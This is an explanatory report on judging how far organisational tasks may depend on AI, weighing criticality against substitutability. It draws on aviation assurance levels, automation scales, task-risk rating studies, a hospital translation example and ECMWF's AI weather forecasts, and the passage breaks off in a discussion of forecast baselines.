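# Deciding how far a task may depend on AI, by substitutability and criticality

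## What does it mean for a task to depend on AI?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from tidying emails to monitoring payments, and someone has to decide how far each task may depend on it. Regulators, safety engineers, clinicians and researchers have all written guidance on that decision, and two considerations recur in it under various names. Criticality is how much harm follows if a task goes wrong or nobody does it. Substitution means that the AI does what a person or an older tool did or could do, rather than adding a check or providing something nobody provided before.

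A task here is a piece of work with an identifiable result, such as translating a form, scoring a loan application or reading a scan. Most jobs contain many tasks. The same AI system can be used for a trivial task and a dangerous one, so approving the system in general does not settle how far either task may depend on it.

People already use AI for serious work. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade about 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Of the conversations the model could assess, 56% concerned work that affects outsiders, is hard to undo or would have serious consequences if done wrong. The sample covers only consumer accounts, not the AI that firms build into their own services.

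### Reliance and dependence

Reliance is acting on an AI's output in a given case. A nurse who hands a patient a machine-translated leaflet relies on the translation. Over-reliance is following the AI when the person would have decided better alone, and under-reliance is not following it when it would have done better.

Experimenters often use a simpler rule. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This is easy to score when the experimenter knows the right answer. But suppose a junior doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI and would have made the same mistake unaided. Under the simpler rule, this is over-reliance. Under a definition that compares the doctor's decision with the unaided one, it is not, because the AI made nothing worse.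 An organisation deciding whether to bring AI into a task wants to know what would change, so the comparison with the unaided person is usually more useful.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that Parasuraman and Riley had already described "misuse" and "disuse" of automation as opposite failures in 1997. Reliance differs from trust. Trust affects whether a person intends to rely on a system, but so do deadlines and workload, and someone short of time may act on the output of a system they do not much trust.

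A task depends on an AI if, without the AI, people would do it worse, later or not at all. Dependence comes in degrees, and how often people use the AI is a poor guide to how much the task depends on it. An office might run every email through an AI, then lose the tool for a week and still send its emails on time and just as well written. A hospital might use a translation model only three times a year, for a language nobody on the staff speaks, and be unable to translate without it.

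Everyday speech blurs the difference between using AI often and depending on it. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (2026), a study of software engineers, uses "dependence" to mean the integration of a technology into routine practice, which need not be a problem. The young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) named chronic use, efficiency and delegation among the things that make a person dependent on a chatbot. The dependent participants did report more frequent use, but some also described mild distress when the chatbot was unavailable. That distress is much closer to the test that matters, which is what happens without the AI.

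*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) judges dependency by how users cope without the AI. The study analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and graded dependency on a four-step scale from none to severe. The instructions to the grading model include the line "Extensive use does not equal dependency", and an exchange of a hundred messages on a complex task is not evidence by itself. Users who get by as usual without the AI are graded "none", however heavily they use it. A medical student who has begun to feel uneasy studying without it is graded "mild", and people who cannot function without it are graded "severe".

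This scale measures a person's distress, whereas an organisation would look at the work, but in both cases the question is what happens without the AI. An organisation is better placed to answer it, because a manager can switch the system off for a day and look at the results. Sharma and colleagues had only what users happened to mention about being without the AI.

Unplanned outages sometimes test whether a task depends on AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, cites a 2024 working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Some investors apparently worked differently when ChatGPT was unavailable, but the associations do not show whether they traded worse.

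*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI in financial firms, describes a similar divide in how regulation has developed. Laws and standards on trustworthy AI, such as the EU's AI Act, concern whether people can safely rely on a system. Rules on operational resilience concern whether a service continues when a system fails. Shelby argues that a firm can meet every trustworthy-AI requirement and still have a critical service that depends on one outside model, with no rehearsed way to continue without it. Different departments tend to be responsible for the two sets of obligations, and they rarely share a register.

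### Two meanings of "substitutability"

Writers on AI use the word "substitutability" and its relatives for two different things, and the confusion can lead to bad decisions.

One meaning of dependence is the extent to which AI replaces the worker. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) describes tasks along eight dimensions and includes a scale from complement, where the AI works alongside the worker, to substitute, where it takes the worker's place. Many real arrangements fall between the two.

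The other meaning concerns whether anything could replace the AI. Shelby defines substitutability as how easily a firm could keep delivering a service if the AI were lost or degraded, whether by adopting another model or by going back to a manual process or fixed rules. The FSB also uses the word in this sense, but it suggests measuring substitutability by the relative cost and performance of widely used AI services, which only covers swapping one AI for another. It treats easily substitutable services as potentially less critical, whereas Shelby keeps criticality and substitutability separate. The FSB surveyed financial authorities and found little evidence that they were assessing substitutability in depth.

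"Substitution" means that an AI takes the place of a person or tool. "Replaceability" is whether the task could continue without the AI. When an AI first takes over from a person, it is usually replaceable, because the person is still there and could take the work back. It becomes less replaceable as that person leaves or forgets how to do the job. An AI that only adds a second check doesn't substitute for anything, but it is replaceable because the task can continue without it, though less safely.

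### An example: the hospital translation model

Suppose a hospital uses a translation model for its surgical consent form and its canteen menu. The hospital has an interpreter on call for patients who speak Polish, but can't find one for patients who speak a particular, much rarer language.

In the Polish consent form example, the model replaces the interpreter in a task where a misunderstanding could lead a patient to agree to an operation she does not want. Does the model do the task at least as well as the interpreter, and who would notice if it did not?

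For the consent form in the rarer language, no interpreter is available for the model to replace. The baseline (whatever the AI is compared against) is therefore a patient who signs something she cannot read, or an operation that has to wait. The hospital has to ask whether a translation of uncertain quality is better than that, and what the surgeon should do when the model is down.

Whether an interpreter should translate the Polish menu, or even check it, depends on more than the cost of their time. Menus list allergens, and a mistranslated warning about nuts could kill someone. Whoever grades the task has to look at what the document contains, not just what it is called.

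The menu in the rarer language is a new service with little at stake apart from allergens, so the hospital has the fewest reasons to hold back here. The use may spread, though, because a ward clerk who has seen the model handle menus may well try it on a discharge letter. Shelby warns that in banks, too, a minor AI tool can become part of a critical service without anyone deciding that it should.

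The example also shows that replaceability can change while substitution stays the same. If the hospital is pleased with the model and cancels the Polish interpreter's contract, the model is still doing what an interpreter used to do. But if the model then fails and no other model or interpreter is ready to step in, the hospital will have the same problem with the Polish consent form as with the form in the rarer language.

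### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before modern AI. A 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, included a list of 11 statements about what each does better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the list. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing and recalling large amounts of information over long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once.

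Taken literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future, and computers have since become good at several things on the human side of the list, including pattern recognition. They also recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter.

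Critics went further, objecting that the list makes no allowance for tasks that people and machines do equally well, or that neither does well, and that it leaves out safety. In the terms used above, it addresses substitution but not criticality. Dekker and Woods rejected the whole approach as resting on a "substitution myth", the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. In their view, handing a job to a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that machines get the work they do better. Even if they are right about what tends to happen, an organisation still needs another way to decide which work machines should do.

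Later researchers replaced the either/or choice with a scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, started from the observation that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, describe the resulting scale, which builds on 1978 work by Sheridan and Verplank and has ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. The levels in between differ in whether the machine suggests, recommends or decides, what information it gives the person, and whether the person chooses, approves or can only veto. Parasuraman and colleagues also divided tasks into four parts (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can have its own level.

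The hospital could therefore let its model offer several draft translations for the interpreter to choose from, issue one unless the interpreter objects, or send its translation straight to the patient. This choice also depends on criticality. Parasuraman and colleagues advised low to moderate automation of decisions and actions when the stakes are high, because a person left out of the process may be unable to take over when the machine fails. These levels of automation are still disputed, partly because they describe little of how the person and the machine work together, as Irons and colleagues note.

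### In the loop and on the loop

Current policy documents more often use two phrases from control engineering, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) illustrates their origin with a diagram by Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, in which a person joins a circuit of sensors and actuators that could run without them. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene, but the system continues if they do nothing.

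*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a human as in the loop when the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution, and as on the loop when the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. A compulsory sign-off therefore puts someone in the loop, even if it has become routine.

A person in the loop is not necessarily checking the AI's work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that routine approval, or rubber-stamping, provides no oversight. A surgeon who must approve each consent form in the rarer language is in the loop by definition, even though she cannot read the forms. Readers also cannot tell from either phrase whether the person could do the task without the AI.

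*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises serious actions, and in machine learning, the person's responses help train the model. A policy that requires "a human in the loop" could mean any of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which supervises the EU institutions' handling of personal data, advises that oversight should be proportionate to the risk.

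### Several schemes and no standard

There is no agreed standard for using these considerations to decide how far a task may depend on AI. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) sorts tasks by risk and complexity and gives the AI one of three roles: working alone, assisting, or criticising people's decisions. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, assigns a level of autonomy based on the consequence of an error, how clearly the task is defined, how easily someone can verify the output, and how well the AI has performed on that kind of task. Shelby uses a matrix of criticality and replaceability. Other schemes weigh model influence, meaning how much the AI's output counts relative to the other evidence, against the harm a wrong decision would cause.

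These schemes overlap a good deal but can treat the same task differently. The consent form in the rarer language is hard to verify and an error could have serious consequences, so the *HAIF* matrix would restrict the use of AI. Afroogh and colleagues would keep the AI involved under close human oversight, and see no justification for leaving it out of a task entirely. Neither scheme accounts for the lack of an interpreter. Shelby's matrix does, but as a reason to plan for losing the model, not as a reason to use or refuse it.

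## How is the criticality of a task judged?

Criticality differs from risk, which engineers usually define as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). A more accurate model lowers the risk by making errors less frequent. It does not make the task less critical, because a wrong insulin dose harms a patient just as much whether a person or an AI calculated it. An organisation can therefore start judging criticality before it has chosen an AI.

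### What makes an error harmful

Severity is the size of the harm to each person. A wrong date in a staff newsletter is annoying, whereas a misplaced decimal point in a child's morphine dose can kill the child.

Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm. A library that suspends the wrong borrower's card can restore it the same afternoon, but a clinic that emails a patient's HIV result to her employer cannot undo the disclosure, even if it apologises and pays compensation.

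The same task can affect very different numbers of people. A teacher who lets an AI mark a set of essays may be unfair to thirty pupils, while an exam board that uses the same AI with the same instructions may be unfair to every pupil in the country who sat the paper.

Errors also do more damage when nobody notices them in time. If an AI scrambles the columns of a spreadsheet, whoever opens the file will probably notice at once. But if an AI leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary of a patient's records, the summary still reads well, so the doctor has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

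Even when someone notices an error, they need time to correct it. A payroll clerk who spots a wrong salary on Tuesday can fix it before Friday's payment, but an air traffic controller may have only seconds to correct a wrong instruction.

How an organisation arranges the work partly determines whether people notice an error and how long they have to act on it. If a hospital stops asking a pharmacist to check prescriptions, a prescribing error becomes more dangerous, even though the prescriptions are the same. So a change in the checks is a reason to grade the task again.

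Error and interruption can also do different amounts of harm. A solicitor drafting a will can usually wait a week for a broken tool to be fixed, but a mistake in the will might not be found until after the client has died. An emergency call centre can tolerate some clumsy wording in its call notes, but it cannot stop answering the phone. A single grade hides this difference, so it makes sense to grade error and interruption separately.

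### How aviation and industry grade failures

For decades, aircraft engineers have worked out what would happen if each function of an aircraft failed, and put each failure into one of five classes. The class determines how rare the failure must be. It also determines the design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously developers must build and check the software and electronics involved.

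| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average rate | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to fly reliably | 1 in 10 million flight hours | B |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, discomfort, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | C |
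| Minor | Slightly heavier workload, some inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

These rates come from European guidance on large aeroplanes, and American guidance has the same rates for the three most serious classes. The rate for minor failures is only a reference point, and manufacturers do not have to calculate it.

The rates apply to the failure of a function, such as keeping the aircraft at a set altitude, not to the software on its own. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody could confirm the top target by testing alone. The main software standard, DO-178C, therefore specifies the work developers must do. It has 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence at the top level requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, and that developers cannot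 get there from everyday reliability just by trying harder, because critical systems need different methods.

The same failure can belong in different classes on different aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives the example of a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. Level D may be enough for such a system on a small drone, but on an airliner, loss of control would be catastrophic.

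Engineers can also get the class wrong by misjudging whether people will notice a failure and correct it in time. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which was not AI, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond promptly. Two crews could not regain control, and 346 people died.

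Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the MCAS crashes as egregious but typical. They report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements, which had missed or misjudged a hazard. For an organisation grading its own tasks, this suggests spending more effort on working out what could go wrong than on refining its grading scale.

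Factories, refineries and railways use a related system of safety integrity levels (SILs), from the international standard IEC 61508. A SIL applies to a protective function, such as a valve that shuts off the gas when the pressure gets too high. For a function that is rarely needed, SIL 1 allows between one failure in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The level depends on how much of the risk the function has to remove, so a plant that adds an independent relief valve may need a lower SIL for the shut-off valve. An organisation can apply the same reasoning to an AI, which does not need to be as dependable if something independent of it would stop the harm.

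Bloomfield and Rushby call how rare a failure should be a social and political question, which engineering cannot settle. They point out that people seem to tolerate deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains. They also mention a judgement that being killed by a self-driving vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than being killed by a human driver.

### Applying these grades to AI

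An AI function can have a DAL like any other function, because the level depends on what happens if the function fails. Doing the work required for that level is harder. Engineers normally trace each requirement for the aircraft to the part of the design that fulfils it. The FAA explains that they cannot do this with a neural network, because nobody can connect its thousands of numerical weights to particular requirements. It concludes that existing guidance on software and complex hardware is inadequate for AI that has learned its task from data.

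The FAA's roadmap proposes starting with functions whose failure would be minor and moving to more critical ones as experience builds up. It also separates AI that developers train and then freeze from AI that keeps learning in service. Developers can assess each frozen version before it flies, but the FAA treats assurance for AI that keeps learning as a research topic. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, and the FAA intends to update it periodically.

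Some researchers are already working on the top level. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* gives examples of requirements developers could write to deal with the unpredictable behaviour of an opaque AI component.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a separate scale for how the AI and the person share the work. At level 0 the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it decides or acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels describe autonomy rather than criticality, so even a level 1 assistant can contribute to a catastrophic decision. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends matching the effort put into assurance to both the safety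 risk and how much people rely on the system.

Much of the European framework was still in draft in September 2026. EASA published the second issue of its guidance, which covers levels 1 and 2, in March 2024. In June 2026 it opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed third issue, which would extend the guidance to level 3. Its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which respond to the EU's AI Act, date from November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework in the rules for each part of aviation.

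The industry is writing its own standard for machine learning in aircraft. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. A presentation on the standard from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date.

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the UK, Canada and the US published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. In their view, how much scrutiny an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and on its autonomy. They expect developers to build on existing nuclear safety engineering. The paper's principles are not binding.

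### How critical is the work people give a chatbot?

Few workplaces have anything like aviation's hazard analysis. Shao and colleagues at Stanford tried to grade the criticality of ordinary tasks using only Claude conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. A language model judged whether anyone could reverse each task's result, who would see it (only the user, an internal team or the public), and how much financial, legal or safety impact it might have. The model then put the task into one of four tiers.

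| Tier | What it covers | Share of assessable conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private, fully reversible tasks with no lasting consequences | 20% |
| Operational | Internal tasks with moderate stakes, at least partly reversible | 24% |
| Consequential | Tasks that affect outsiders, are hard to undo or have a high internal cost if they go wrong | 44% |
| High stakes | Irreversible tasks, or tasks with a major public, financial or legal impact | 12% |

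The shares leave out the 34% of conversations that contained no task to act on, so consequential or high-stakes work made up about 37% of all conversations.

To compare fields, the researchers numbered the tiers from 0 to 3 and took the average for each field. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average, 2.14, and about 24% of its conversations were high stakes. Business support averaged 1.75, career support 1.70, software development 1.37, and academic coursework 1.06, the lowest.

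Personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked surprisingly low, second to last at 1.19. One likely reason is that the tiers give weight to effects on outsiders, whereas a health question usually concerns only the person asking. The category also mixes health with lifestyle, so a few dangerous questions could have little effect on the average. A hospital using these tiers would need to give more weight to harm to a single person.

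Users behaved differently when the stakes were higher. The average conversation grew from 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and requests became more precise. The share of conversations in which people used the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. People asked for explanations or more detail in 21% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 11% of consequential ones. But dividing the work into smaller steps peaked in the consequential tier and dipped slightly in the high-stakes one.

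This is encouraging, but a longer conversation is not necessarily a better check. The researchers could see only the chat, so they could not tell whether the corrections were right or whether a lawyer later read the contract.

The researchers' check of the grading also doesn't show how often the model would agree with a person on new conversations. They tested each of the model's scoring instructions on ten conversations that they had labelled by hand. The model agreed with their labels 56% of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until it agreed every time on those same conversations. The shares are therefore best read as rough proportions.

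### Rating tasks across whole occupations

In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six AI models rate 609 tasks from written job descriptions, scoring each from 0 to 5 for risk and for reward. The tasks came from 27 computer occupations in O*NET, a US database of what workers do. Risk meant the extra harm that might come from an expert using a language model instead of working alone. Reward meant the time or money saved once the expert had checked the output.

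The researchers averaged the six ratings and found 74 low-risk, 461 medium-risk and 74 high-risk tasks. About half of the low-risk and medium-risk tasks offered a high reward, but only one high-risk task did. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because reward is calculated after subtracting the effort of checking, and risky work needs more checking. Cybersecurity work, such as testing systems for weaknesses, accounted for 74% of the high-risk tasks. Chawla and colleagues see the 233 tasks with medium risk and high reward as the best place to use AI.

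Tasks within one job also varied widely, so an organisation that gave the whole job a single grade would miss these differences. For example, the models rated the reward higher than the risk for most of the work that document management specialists do, but rated the risk higher for overseeing document security.

This measure of risk differs from criticality because an expert's task can be very dangerous and still score low if an AI adds little to the danger. The score is useful for deciding whether to add an AI to an expert's work, but it could mislead a manager who is thinking of removing the expert.

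Six human experts checked a subset of the ratings, and the researchers report high agreement. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, found less agreement. They divided 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities and had four models score each activity for technical feasibility (0 to 3) and for the harm to the business or to people if the AI failed (1 to 5). On the harm scale, 1 meant a minor inefficiency, 4 meant serious litigation and 5 meant injury or death. A panel of 31 experts then rated 100 of the activities.

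Experts and models put the activities in much the same order for feasibility, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. They agreed less on risk, where the models' correlation was 0.57 with technology experts and 0.53 with experts in law, ethics and management. The gap between the experts' and models' risk scores was widest for the 34 activities on which the models' scores differed most from one another. On those, the average risk score was 2.51 for the models, 2.69 for the technology experts and 2.86 for the other experts.

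Gao and Huang think that experts score these activities higher because they know who would be held liable. That is plausible, but the models may have rated the harder cases poorly, since all four were fairly small ones from 2024. The experts were also not always more cautious, as their ratings were slightly lower than the models' on the 49 activities for which all four models gave the same risk score.

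Gao and Huang then estimated how far AI could take over each occupation, using the models' risk scores without adjusting them to match the experts'. Their rules set an activity's score to zero if failure could injure or kill someone, and capped it at 0.3 out of 1 if failure could lead to serious litigation. Only 41 of the 923 occupations scored 0.6 or more. So the finding that risk protects many jobs follows partly from the rules. When Gao and Huang made the rules looser or stricter, the scores changed but the ranking of the occupations hardly did.

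People will probably agree more easily on what an AI can do than on how much a failure would matter, so it makes sense for people from different parts of an organisation to grade a task separately and discuss their differences before settling on a number.

### What happens when a scheme multiplies the factors

Some schemes turn the ingredients into a single score. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose one for AI agents in drug development, meaning systems that plan their own steps and use software tools. The formula is:

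R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient)

A is a number from 1 to 10 for what the agent does, from looking up information (1) through making recommendations (5 or 6) to changing its own decision rules as it learns (10). The multipliers for reversibility and transparency are each 1, 1.25 or 1.5, rising as the result becomes harder to undo or explain. The patient multiplier is 1, 1.25, 1.5 or 3, with 3 for direct patient care or a safety-critical action. The final score is low below 5, moderate from 5 to 10, high from 10 to 20, very high from 20 to 35, and critical above 35. Higher bands require more testing, documentation and monitoring.

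Assessors work out the score before accounting for human review or other safeguards. They are also supposed to base A on what the agent could do if its controls failed, not only on what it has permission to do.

Burugupalli and colleagues applied the formula to four uses, then repeated the calculation with the multipliers reduced from 1.25 to 1.1, from 1.5 to 1.25 and from 3 to 2.

| Use | Original calculation | Original score | Score with smaller multipliers |
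|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing trial sites | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 | 6.9, moderate | 6.1, moderate |
| Analysing how common a disease is and how doctors treat it | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 | 10.0, high | 8.8, moderate |
| Suggesting how to rescue slow recruitment | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 | 11.7, high | 8.0, moderate |
| Comparing trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 30.4, very high | 17.6, high |

The top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, but three of the four uses dropped a band and the middle two changed places. Their order depends on the middle multiplier, m. The recruitment tool scores 6m³ and the disease analysis scores 8m, so the recruitment tool is rated riskier only if m² is more than 8/6, or m is above about 1.15. The original value was 1.25 and the smaller one was 1.1, and no data support choosing one over the other. Burugupalli and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative and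 say that organisations should set their own.

The disease analysis also scores exactly at the threshold between moderate and high criticality. If the patient multiplier were 1.24 instead of 1.25, the analysis would score 9.9 and need less evidence, even though the work would be the same.

To keep dangerous uses from being rated too low, the scheme counts any use with a patient multiplier of 3 as at least very high, whatever the formula gives. For the consent form in the rarer language, translation might rate 2 for what the AI does, since it involves little judgement. If all three multipliers are at their maximum, the score is 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 13.5, which is only high. An agent that rewrites its own rules but has no effect on patients, and whose work is transparent and easy to undo, scores 10 and falls in the same band. The safeguard moves the consent form up to very high.

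The score also combines criticality with autonomy. If the hospital gave its AI less freedom to act, the score would fall even though a mistake on the form would do as much harm as before. An organisation using a formula like this should record the possible harm separately, so that a low score for autonomy does not hide it.

Nobody yet knows whether two assessors scoring the same use would agree. Burugupalli and colleagues plan to test this over 12 to 18 months. Until then, a score like this is better for separating the most worrying uses from the least worrying than for deciding cases near a boundary.

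### When a "minor" label misleads

A task can look minor because the harm from its errors happens elsewhere. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to name and file scans. A surgeon who plans an operation from a scan filed under the wrong patient could remove a healthy kidney, even though filing is clerical work and a misfiled scan seems easy to correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that many system failures come from drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who looked at the people and institutions around two AI systems, one for monitoring prescription drugs and one for face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both cases.

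Averages can hide the problem too. In Gao and Huang's example, an AI could safely take over only four of a task's five steps. On average, the task looks 80% automatable, but somebody still has to be there for the fifth step. They therefore give the whole task the score of its worst step. The equivalent for criticality would be to give a task the grade of the most serious work that relies on it.

Taken literally, that rule would make almost every task in a hospital critical, since most contribute to patient care. EASA suggests a sensible limit in its approach to AI tools used by aviation organisations. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. If safety-related work relies on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The hospital's filing system could keep its minor grade as long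 as someone always confirms the patient's identity on the scan before surgery, without relying on the AI's label.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose a benefits office receives two million letters a year and uses an AI to send each one to the right team. If the AI misdirects one in 200, 10,000 letters a year go to the wrong team. Most of the delays will be a nuisance, but some will cause people to miss a rent payment. Different clerks tend to make different mistakes, but a single model may make the same one every time, for example with letters from people who have two surnames. Those people would then wait longer whenever they write.

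Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. They leave open how to weigh many small harms, such as distress caused by chatbots, against the risk of one serious accident at a chemical plant. Neither VITAL's formula nor the tiers that Shao and colleagues used account for how often the agent does the task. An organisation using schemes like these has to estimate the yearly number of errors itself and find out whether they affect the same people.

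## When does an AI take the place of a person or a tool?

An organisation that knows how much harm an error in a task could do still has to work out what, if anything, the AI would replace. An AI can replace a person or an older tool, add a second check to work that people already do, or do something nobody did before. In each case, the organisation has a different baseline to compare the AI with and a different fallback if the AI fails.

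| Case | Example | Baseline | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI replaces a person | A speech model types up a doctor's dictated letters, as a secretary used to | The secretary's letters | The secretary, while the hospital still employs one |
| The AI replaces an older tool | An AI model forecasts the weather, as a physics-based model used to | The older model's forecasts | The older model, while someone still runs it |
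| The AI adds a second check | An AI compares prescriptions with patients' allergies after a pharmacist has done the same | The pharmacist working alone | The pharmacist working alone |
| The AI does something nobody did before | A chatbot answers tenants' questions at night, when the housing office is closed | No answer until the morning | No answer until the morning |

People often do work that isn't in their job description. A secretary who hears "fifty milligrams" of a drug that doctors usually give in five-milligram doses may call the doctor to check. If the hospital compares the secretary with an AI only on typing errors, it will leave those calls out of the baseline.

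AI is easiest to give up when it only adds an extra check, as long as the original check stays as careful as it was. If a pharmacist starts checking for allergies less carefully because she expects the AI to catch them, the AI has begun to replace part of her work, even though nobody decided that it should.

A new service can also leave people worse off than no service, so the baseline is what they do when there is nobody to ask. A tenant who smells gas at night and finds the housing office closed will probably ring the gas emergency line. If a chatbot answers instead and tells her to open a window and wait, she would have been safer without it.

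The same AI can belong to different cases depending on where it is used in the process. In a 2023 study described by Afroogh and colleagues, Dai and Singh examined where to place an AI in a patient's care. For low-risk patients, the AI worked best as a gatekeeper that screened them before a specialist did, which reduced unnecessary treatment. For high-risk patients, it worked best as a second opinion after the specialist, which made a missed diagnosis less likely. For some patients in between, results were better without the AI. Breast-screening programmes can similarly use an AI to read scans in addition to two radiologists or instead of one of them.

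### Replacing a tool: AI weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is an unusually good test of an AI that replaces a tool, because forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 member and co-operating states, has run an AI system alongside its physics-based model since 25 February 2025.

Both systems start from the "analysis", an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF produces it by combining a recent short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and other sources. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) then uses the laws of physics to calculate what will happen next, at points 9 km apart. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to another. It predicts the state six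 hours ahead, uses that prediction as its next starting point, and repeats.

The first version of AIFS makes one forecast at a time. ECMWF (2025) reported that it beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that together show the range of likely weather (ECMWF, 2025). Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, found that the AI ensemble improved on the physics-based one by up to 25%.

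Those are the best results, and the AI was not more accurate in every case. When Lang and Magnusson checked both ensembles against weather stations, the physics-based one forecast wind speed near the ground better. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on parts of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the rain. The AI underestimated it by more, probably in part because its grid points are about 30 km apart. During a heatwave in France two weeks later, the AI forecast temperatures more accurately than the physics-based ensemble.

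The AI also makes some odd mistakes. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists cases of rain without cloud, which can happen because nothing in the system forces its outputs to be consistent. At a few fixed places, including one in the English Fens, the AI forecast rain day after day under clear skies. ECMWF traced this to a spurious link between soil moisture and rain, and released a corrected version in July 2025. The list also includes a tendency to underestimate the strongest winds around cyclones. An emergency planner therefore needs both the AI, which may be better at predicting a cyclone's path, and the physics-based model, which may be better at predicting the strength of its winds.

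### Choosing a fair baseline

Forecasters disagreed for some time about whether AI models could forecast extreme weather. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models forecast record-breaking heat better than AI models did. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, think such studies made an unfair comparison. Developers usually train single-forecast AI models to minimise average squared error, which pushes the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. A single run of a physics-based model shows one possible outcome, so it is more likely to include an extreme.

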